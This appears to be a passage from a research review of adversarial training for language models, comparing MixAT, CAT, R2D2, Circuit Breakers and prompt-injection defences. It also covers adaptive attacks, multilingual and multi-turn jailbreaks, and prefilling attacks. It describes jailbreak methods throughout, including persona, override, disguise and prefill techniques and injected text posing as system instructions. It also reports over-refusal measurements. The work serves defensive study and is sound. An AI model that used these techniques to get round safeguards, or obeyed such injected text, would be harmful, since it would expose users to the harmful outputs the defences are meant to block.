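A small region around a request's embeddings is unlikely to contain a completely reworded version of it, which may be why CAT gave uneven protection against PAIR. Dékány and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, therefore move the region. They have a language model rewrite the request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, a method called PAP, and then shift the embeddings of the rewritten text. In set notation, where R(x) contains the rewrites of x, training covers

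$$\{\,x'+\delta:\; x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\}.$$

Half of the training batches start from rewritten requests and half from plain ones.

An attacker can try several methods, so Dékány and colleagues also report a worst-case rate, the share of requests for which at least one attack works. They tested direct requests and six attacks on versions of Zephyr-7B. The table also shows how often each model answered the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, which are designed to detect excessive refusal.

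| Training | GCG | PAIR | Worst case | Harmless requests answered | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| R2D2 | 0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| CAT | 5% | 42.5% | 70% | 50.8% | $20 |
| PAP rewrites only | 55% | 15% | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| Rewrites and shifts in separate batches | 10% | 15% | 22.5% | 47.2% | not reported |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% | $11 |
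| MixAT with some GCG attacks | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

R2D2 resisted GCG completely, but for more than three-quarters of the requests, at least one other attack still succeeded. Training on rewrites or embedding shifts alone left a similar gap, and MixAT closed most of it by combining them. MixAT resisted PAIR and TAP almost completely. Both rewrite the request, as PAP does, so this robustness carried over between related attacks. GCG works differently and remained MixAT's main weakness.

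MixAT's worst-case rate was 15% on Qwen2.5-14B and 7.5% on Qwen2.5-32B. The paper's abstract puts it below 20%, but on Llama-3-8B it was 25%.

As the min-max formula predicts, training also worked better when the team updated the attacks as the model changed. When the team instead generated all the training attacks once, on the original model, the worst-case rate rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B.

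### Refused requests and lost ability

These defences barely lower scores on standard benchmarks, but they can make models refuse many more harmless requests. MixAT lowered Zephyr's MMLU accuracy from 56.2% to 55.8%. On XSTest, however, the share of harmless requests answered fell from 98% to 40% for Llama-3-8B and from 99% to 47% for Qwen2.5-32B.

Testers usually give MMLU questions without the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user. Xhonneux and colleagues suspected that the adversarially trained models had learned to refuse mainly in chat format, so they repeated the test with the template. The original Zephyr refused none of 5,700 questions, the CAT version refused 217, and R2D2 refused 308.

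They also wrote 40 harmless requests as commands, in the style of *HarmBench*'s harmful ones. R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it was phrased politely. It had partly learned the form of its training examples, like the reading-comprehension models that learned to ignore a paragraph's last sentence. Zephyr with CAT answered 99% of the commands, but only about half of the XSTest requests in Dékány and colleagues' evaluation.

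The choice of harmless test requests can change how well a method appears to perform. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their Llama-3-8B model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote to resemble their harmful ones. Dékány and colleagues used XSTest to test a published Llama-3-8B model trained with latent attacks, and it answered 63.6% of the harmless requests.

Answers can also get worse without becoming refusals. Fu and Wang had a judge model compare each model's replies with those of an older OpenAI model. After CAT, the win rate fell from 91% to 77% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 91% to 16% for Mistral-7B.

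### What the evaluations miss

Published attack success rates are less precise than they look. *HarmBench* reports a 48% success rate for PAIR against R2D2, Xhonneux and colleagues report 60%, and Dékány and colleagues report 7.5%. The teams used different sets of requests, but chance also affects the results. When Dékány and colleagues generated PAIR attacks on the same CAT model three times, the success rates were 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%. Results varied less for very robust and very weak models.

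Dékány and colleagues found several other blind spots:

- **Number format.** Developers often store parameters with only 4 bits each to save memory. CAT's worst-case rate was 67.5% when the team trained and tested Zephyr this way, but 90% when they did neither. MixAT's rose from 15% to 22.5%.
- **Repeated tries.** Chat systems usually pick words partly at random. More randomness hardly changed MixAT's average success rate, but it made at least one harmful reply in ten tries more likely.
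- **Few requests.** Five of the cheaper tests never succeeded against MixAT on the usual 40 requests. On 240 requests, at least one of them succeeded 6.7% of the time.
- **Luck in training.** Three MixAT runs that differed only in their random seed had the same worst-case rate, but they answered 88%, 74% and 63% of the XSTest requests.

### Training Gemini to ignore hidden instructions

These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that it also fine-tuned its Gemini models against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads for a user. The company generated attacks automatically and trained Gemini to ignore the hidden instructions and carry out the user's request. A model cannot do well in this training by refusing everything, because the desired output is a useful answer.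 Google DeepMind said the training made attacks succeed less often without significantly affecting ordinary performance, but that no model is completely immune.

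## How well do adversarially trained language models resist attacks they were not trained on?

The chat model trained with R2D2 resisted GCG almost completely but often complied when an attacker reworded the request. Measuring how robustness changes as attacks become less similar to the one used in training requires many models trained in the same way. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured this in classifiers built from language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*.

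The adversarially trained classifiers came from two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. In each model, a layer that chooses between two labels replaced the one that predicts the next token. Each classifier learned one task, such as spotting spam or judging which of two conversations shows the more harmless assistant.

The team used three attacks, all of which add a short string to the input and leave the rest alone:

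- GCG optimises 10 tokens for each input separately.
- BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time. It keeps the seven most promising versions at each stage and uses no gradients.
- RandomToken tries 10 random tokens, then another 10, until something works or the budget runs out.

An attack counted as a success only if the model had classified the unaltered input correctly.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

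### Training in rounds

Each round of adversarial training had three steps:

1. Attack 200 training examples with GCG, using the current model, and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and the unaltered training data, with at most 800 from the pool.
3. Train the model on these examples.

The sampling favours attacks that are recent or cause a high loss. Howe and colleagues also raised the number of GCG steps from 8 to 64 during training, because weak attacks hardly ever succeeded against the later models.

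On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds of adversarial training. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training on ImageNet had lowered image models' accuracy on unaltered images by many points. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that they used more overall.

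The team then changed the attack:

| Attack in training | Attack in testing | Did robustness carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | Yes, at every size |
| GCG | BEAST | Yes, at every size |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string 90% of the way through | Mainly in larger models |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string at the start | Not reliably at any size |
| RandomToken | GCG | A little, in small models |

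The second row is less impressive than it looks because BEAST is a weaker attack than GCG. Resistance to BEAST rose roughly in proportion to resistance to GCG, and larger models had no particular advantage.

The position of the string mattered more than the method used to find it. The models may have partly learned to disregard odd text near the end of an input, which would help against a string placed 90% of the way through but not against one at the start. Jia and Liang's reading-comprehension model had a similar weakness. The result for strings at the start comes from a single training run per model size, because that attack takes a lot of compute.

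The advantage of larger models also depended on the task. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, resisted strings placed inside the prompt on the spam task, but it did not resist them on the harder task of comparing conversations.

Training on random tokens lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models improved less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models rely on simple cues, so merely seeing inputs with strange endings helps them. Larger models start out harder to fool and need stronger attacks to learn anything new.

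### What it costs to keep up

A developer can always train for longer, and an attacker can always search for longer. Howe and colleagues therefore asked how fast the attacker's costs rise as the developer spends more. Let D be the total compute spent on adversarial training, and A the compute an attacker needs per input to succeed 2% of the time. Their trend lines have the form

$$A\approx c\,D^{\,s},$$

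and s was below 1 for every model size they studied. Suppose s = 0.5. If the developer spends four times as much on training, the attacker has to spend only twice as much to keep succeeding 2% of the time. If both spend four times as much, the attacker has twice the compute needed, and the success rate rises above 2%.

It rises smoothly, because success follows a similar law. Where p is the success rate and C the compute spent on the attack, the fitted curves are

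$$\frac{p}{1-p}=k\,C^{\,a}.$$

If a = 1, doubling the compute doubles the odds that an attack succeeds. A 2% success rate rises to about 4%, and a 90% success rate rises to about 95%. The success rate increases gradually with compute, so there is no threshold at which attacks start to work.

The attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models. For the same D, A was higher, and if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. I would not rely much on that forecast, because it extrapolates from models of at most 12 billion parameters, and because part of the trend arises simply from each attack step having to run the model, which takes more compute when the model is larger. The exponent was also worse for the defender when the attacker used a method or position not seen in training.

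The developer has an advantage that the exponent does not measure, because a model only has to be trained once. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's pre-training compute succeeded about half the time against undefended models. Adversarial training with ten times the compute of that single attack reduced its success rate to below 10%.

### What classifiers leave out

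Howe and colleagues used classifiers, which let them compare models across three orders of magnitude in size and tell with certainty whether an attack had worked. The results also apply fairly directly to content filters, which are classifiers. But a two-label task avoids two problems that make chat models hard to defend: a harmful answer can be worded in many ways, and the model may refuse too often.

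The range of attacks was also narrow. All of them insert a short, mostly meaningless string, and none rewords the input or uses arguments to persuade the model. In two of the six tasks, the instructions even told the model to ignore anything after the relevant words.

Howe and colleagues' only test on chat models used harmful requests and versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had already safety-trained. Larger models resisted GCG better, but the team did not adversarially train these models, so the test doesn't measure whether robustness carries over to attacks not used in training. They also note that continuous attacks generate training examples with less compute than GCG, which might improve the exponent for the defender.

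### When the attacker adapts to the defence

Real attackers aren't limited to a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using methods that seemed likely to beat each one. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

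All of the automated attacks repeat a loop of proposing inputs, scoring the results and using the best to propose more. In the search version, a language model rewrites promising earlier attempts. The reinforcement learning version updates the attacking model's parameters based on how its attempts score. This attacking model gets 32 sessions of five attempts against each target, or 160 attempts in total. Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one defence, because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable.

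People did better than the automated search. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes and collectively beat every challenge, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selection of them.

Three of the 12 defences work by training the model:

- **StruQ** teaches a model to keep trusted instructions separate from untrusted data, and to ignore any instructions in the data. The attacker had to make the model output a fixed phrase, and reinforcement learning achieved this in every case tested.
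- **Meta SecAlign** uses preference training to favour answers to the user's request over answers to an injected one. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the reported success rate was 2% with the benchmark's stored attacks. Nasr and colleagues' search reached 96%.
- **Circuit Breakers** aims to stop jailbreaks by changing the model's internal activations. Reinforcement learning beat it on 100% of the *HarmBench* requests.

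The successful attacks on these defences mostly passed off the attacker's text as instructions from the system itself.

### Is Circuit Breakers adversarial training?

Andy Zou and colleagues introduced Circuit Breakers in 2024 as an alternative to adversarial training, and it needs no attacks during training. It therefore does not fit Nasr and colleagues' description of all three methods as training on generated adversarial examples.

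The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful text and on ordinary text. Write r for the original model's activations on a piece of text and r′ for those of the copy. The two losses are

$$\text{harmful text: }\max\big(0,\cos(r,r')\big),\qquad \text{ordinary text: }\|r-r'\|_2 .$$

The loss on harmful text is zero once the new activations point at least 90 degrees away from the old ones. The loss on ordinary text penalizes changes to the activations. If a jailbreak gets the model to start a harmful answer, the new activations should prevent it from continuing coherently, however the attack is worded.

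The idea is attractive because the developer does not have to anticipate the attack. But the 100% success rate means that attackers could still find inputs that led to harmful answers without triggering the change. This result is evidence against one alternative to adversarial training, but it is not evidence about whether training on some attacks protects a model against others.

### How close is the parallel with images?

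Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with those of image models trained on fixed or weak perturbations, citing the work on one-step training. They argue that only optimising attacks inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

StruQ and Meta SecAlign most resemble Jia and Liang's retrained model, which had learned to handle one particular pattern of distracting text. They are only loosely parallel to one-step training, because that method computes new attacks against the current model and failed mainly through gradient masking. Wong and colleagues, whom Nasr and colleagues cite, made a version of one-step training work.

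The study also did not include R2D2, CAT or MixAT, the chat-model defences that do optimise attacks during training. The closest defence it tested was Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector fine-tuned with a min-max objective. The detector has to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text it is checking, and failure suggests that the text contains instructions. Attacks using reinforcement learning evaded it in every case and redirected the main model to the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The successful attack redefined the task instead of openly replacing it, and the inner maximisation in Data Sentinel's training probably did not search for attacks of this kind.

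The new success rates do not show how much harder each defence made the attacker's job. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed a large budget because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. An attacker with 160 tries would also do better than a stored attack used once, even if neither adapted to the defence. Howe and colleagues' approach is more informative about the effort required. A defence that an attacker can always beat may still be worth having if it multiplies that effort, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters, for example, remain useful against unsophisticated attackers.

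### Results by type of attack in 2026

Newer tests cover a wider range of attacks, but the models they use have safety training that differs or is undisclosed, so the results can show that a model resists one attack and not another, but not whether adversarial training is the reason.

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tried five families of attack on seven open models, with 50 prompts per family. The prompts asked directly, assigned the model an unrestricted persona, framed the request as hypothetical, claimed to override the safety rules, or disguised the wording with codes and similar tricks. Another model judged the replies, and the first six columns count a reply if it was at least partly harmful:

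| Model | Direct | Persona | Hypothetical | Override | Disguised | All five | All five, fully harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 62% | 94% | 36% | 72% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4% | 2% | 82% | 6% | 60% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 6% | 66% | 8% | 62% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0% | 14% | 56% | 4% | 56% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 0% | 6% | 32% | 0% | 62% | 20.0% | 2.8% |
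| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 6% | 26% | 0% | 60% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 2% | 18% | 2% | 64% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

Apart from Mistral-7B, the models resisted personas and overrides nearly as well as direct requests, but all of them did much worse on disguised requests. A tester who used only personas and overrides would have judged Llama-3.2-3B very safe, even though it gave at least partly harmful replies to 82% of the hypothetical requests.

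The overall pattern is more believable than the exact percentages. Most of the counted replies were only partly harmful, and just 7.1% of replies to disguised requests were fully harmful. The judge, Phi-4, was also one of the seven models tested. Nobody has validated its judgments, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates.

Automatic judges can be misleading. An earlier scoring rule, which looked for standard refusal phrases, gave an attack success rate of 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.8% for Llama-3-8B. The gap was largely due to the rule recognising only straight apostrophes, so that it counted refusals with curly ones as successful attacks.

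Success rates can also change when an attack unfolds over several messages. In Cisco's *proprietary problems*, attacks on 15 models succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time with single messages, and between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time over several. The ranking of the models also changed. The success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose by more than 54 percentage points, while all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks over several messages better than single-message attacks.

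### Results by language

Developers do most safety training in English, so translating a harmful request is a simple way to test whether that training carries over to other languages. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten models in English and in 78 languages with little training data. Of the requests a model had handled safely in English, an average of 21.9% to 44.4%, depending on the model, drew an unsafe reply when translated.

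This measure can show an effect of language where there is none. If a model complies at random with 30% of harmful requests in every language, it will still answer in Swahili 30% of the requests it refused in English. The measure also leaves out requests that the model answers only in English. Migone calculated the same quantity from the same replies in three ways, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method.

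Koyejo (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, compared 61 configurations of closed models across ten languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. A statistical model separated each configuration's general robustness from the difficulty of the request, the difficulty of the language, and any further gap specific to that request in that language. This further gap was largest for some requests involving physical harm, such as theft and weapons. Severe mistranslations accounted for some of the most extreme cases.

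Other tests found smaller gaps. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe replies to none of 75 requests in English and to 35 of 375 (9.3%) in five other languages. With only 75 requests, the true English rate could be as high as about 4%. The note contrasts this result with a 79% attack success rate against GPT-4 in late 2023 and suggests that multilingual safety training has improved. This is weak evidence of a trend because the models differ.

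Differences between models can be larger than differences between languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports attack success rates for requests translated into nine languages, including Albanian and Bulgarian. The rates never exceeded 0.6% for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, but ranged from 7.8% to 25.8% for an Olmo model with 32 billion. Safety can evidently extend to many languages, though it is unclear from these figures whether the Qwen model had been trained on refusals in each of them.

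Combining two weaknesses does not necessarily make an attack more effective, either. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026) examines an attack that presents a harmful request as a pattern to complete. The attack worked on models from several companies, but requiring the answer in a language with little safety training consistently made it less successful. This may be partly because models tend to be less coherent in such languages.

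### Writing the start of the answer

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply, which the model would normally write itself. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) point out in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that anyone running an open-weight model can do this. These models also depend mainly on their own training for protection, while companies with closed models can add external defences.

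In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers started each of its replies with the same short text, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%. Its refusals seem to depend heavily on how the reply begins.

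Training can reduce this weakness to prefilling. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, refusal training gave most of the protection, and training on continuous attacks added some more. They used a much smaller model and different prefilled openings, so the same training might not protect a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro as well.

Some closed models have proved much more expensive to break. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. The costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. The testers broke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The leaderboard ranks each model's safeguards as a whole, so some of the difference may come from external filters rather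 than training.
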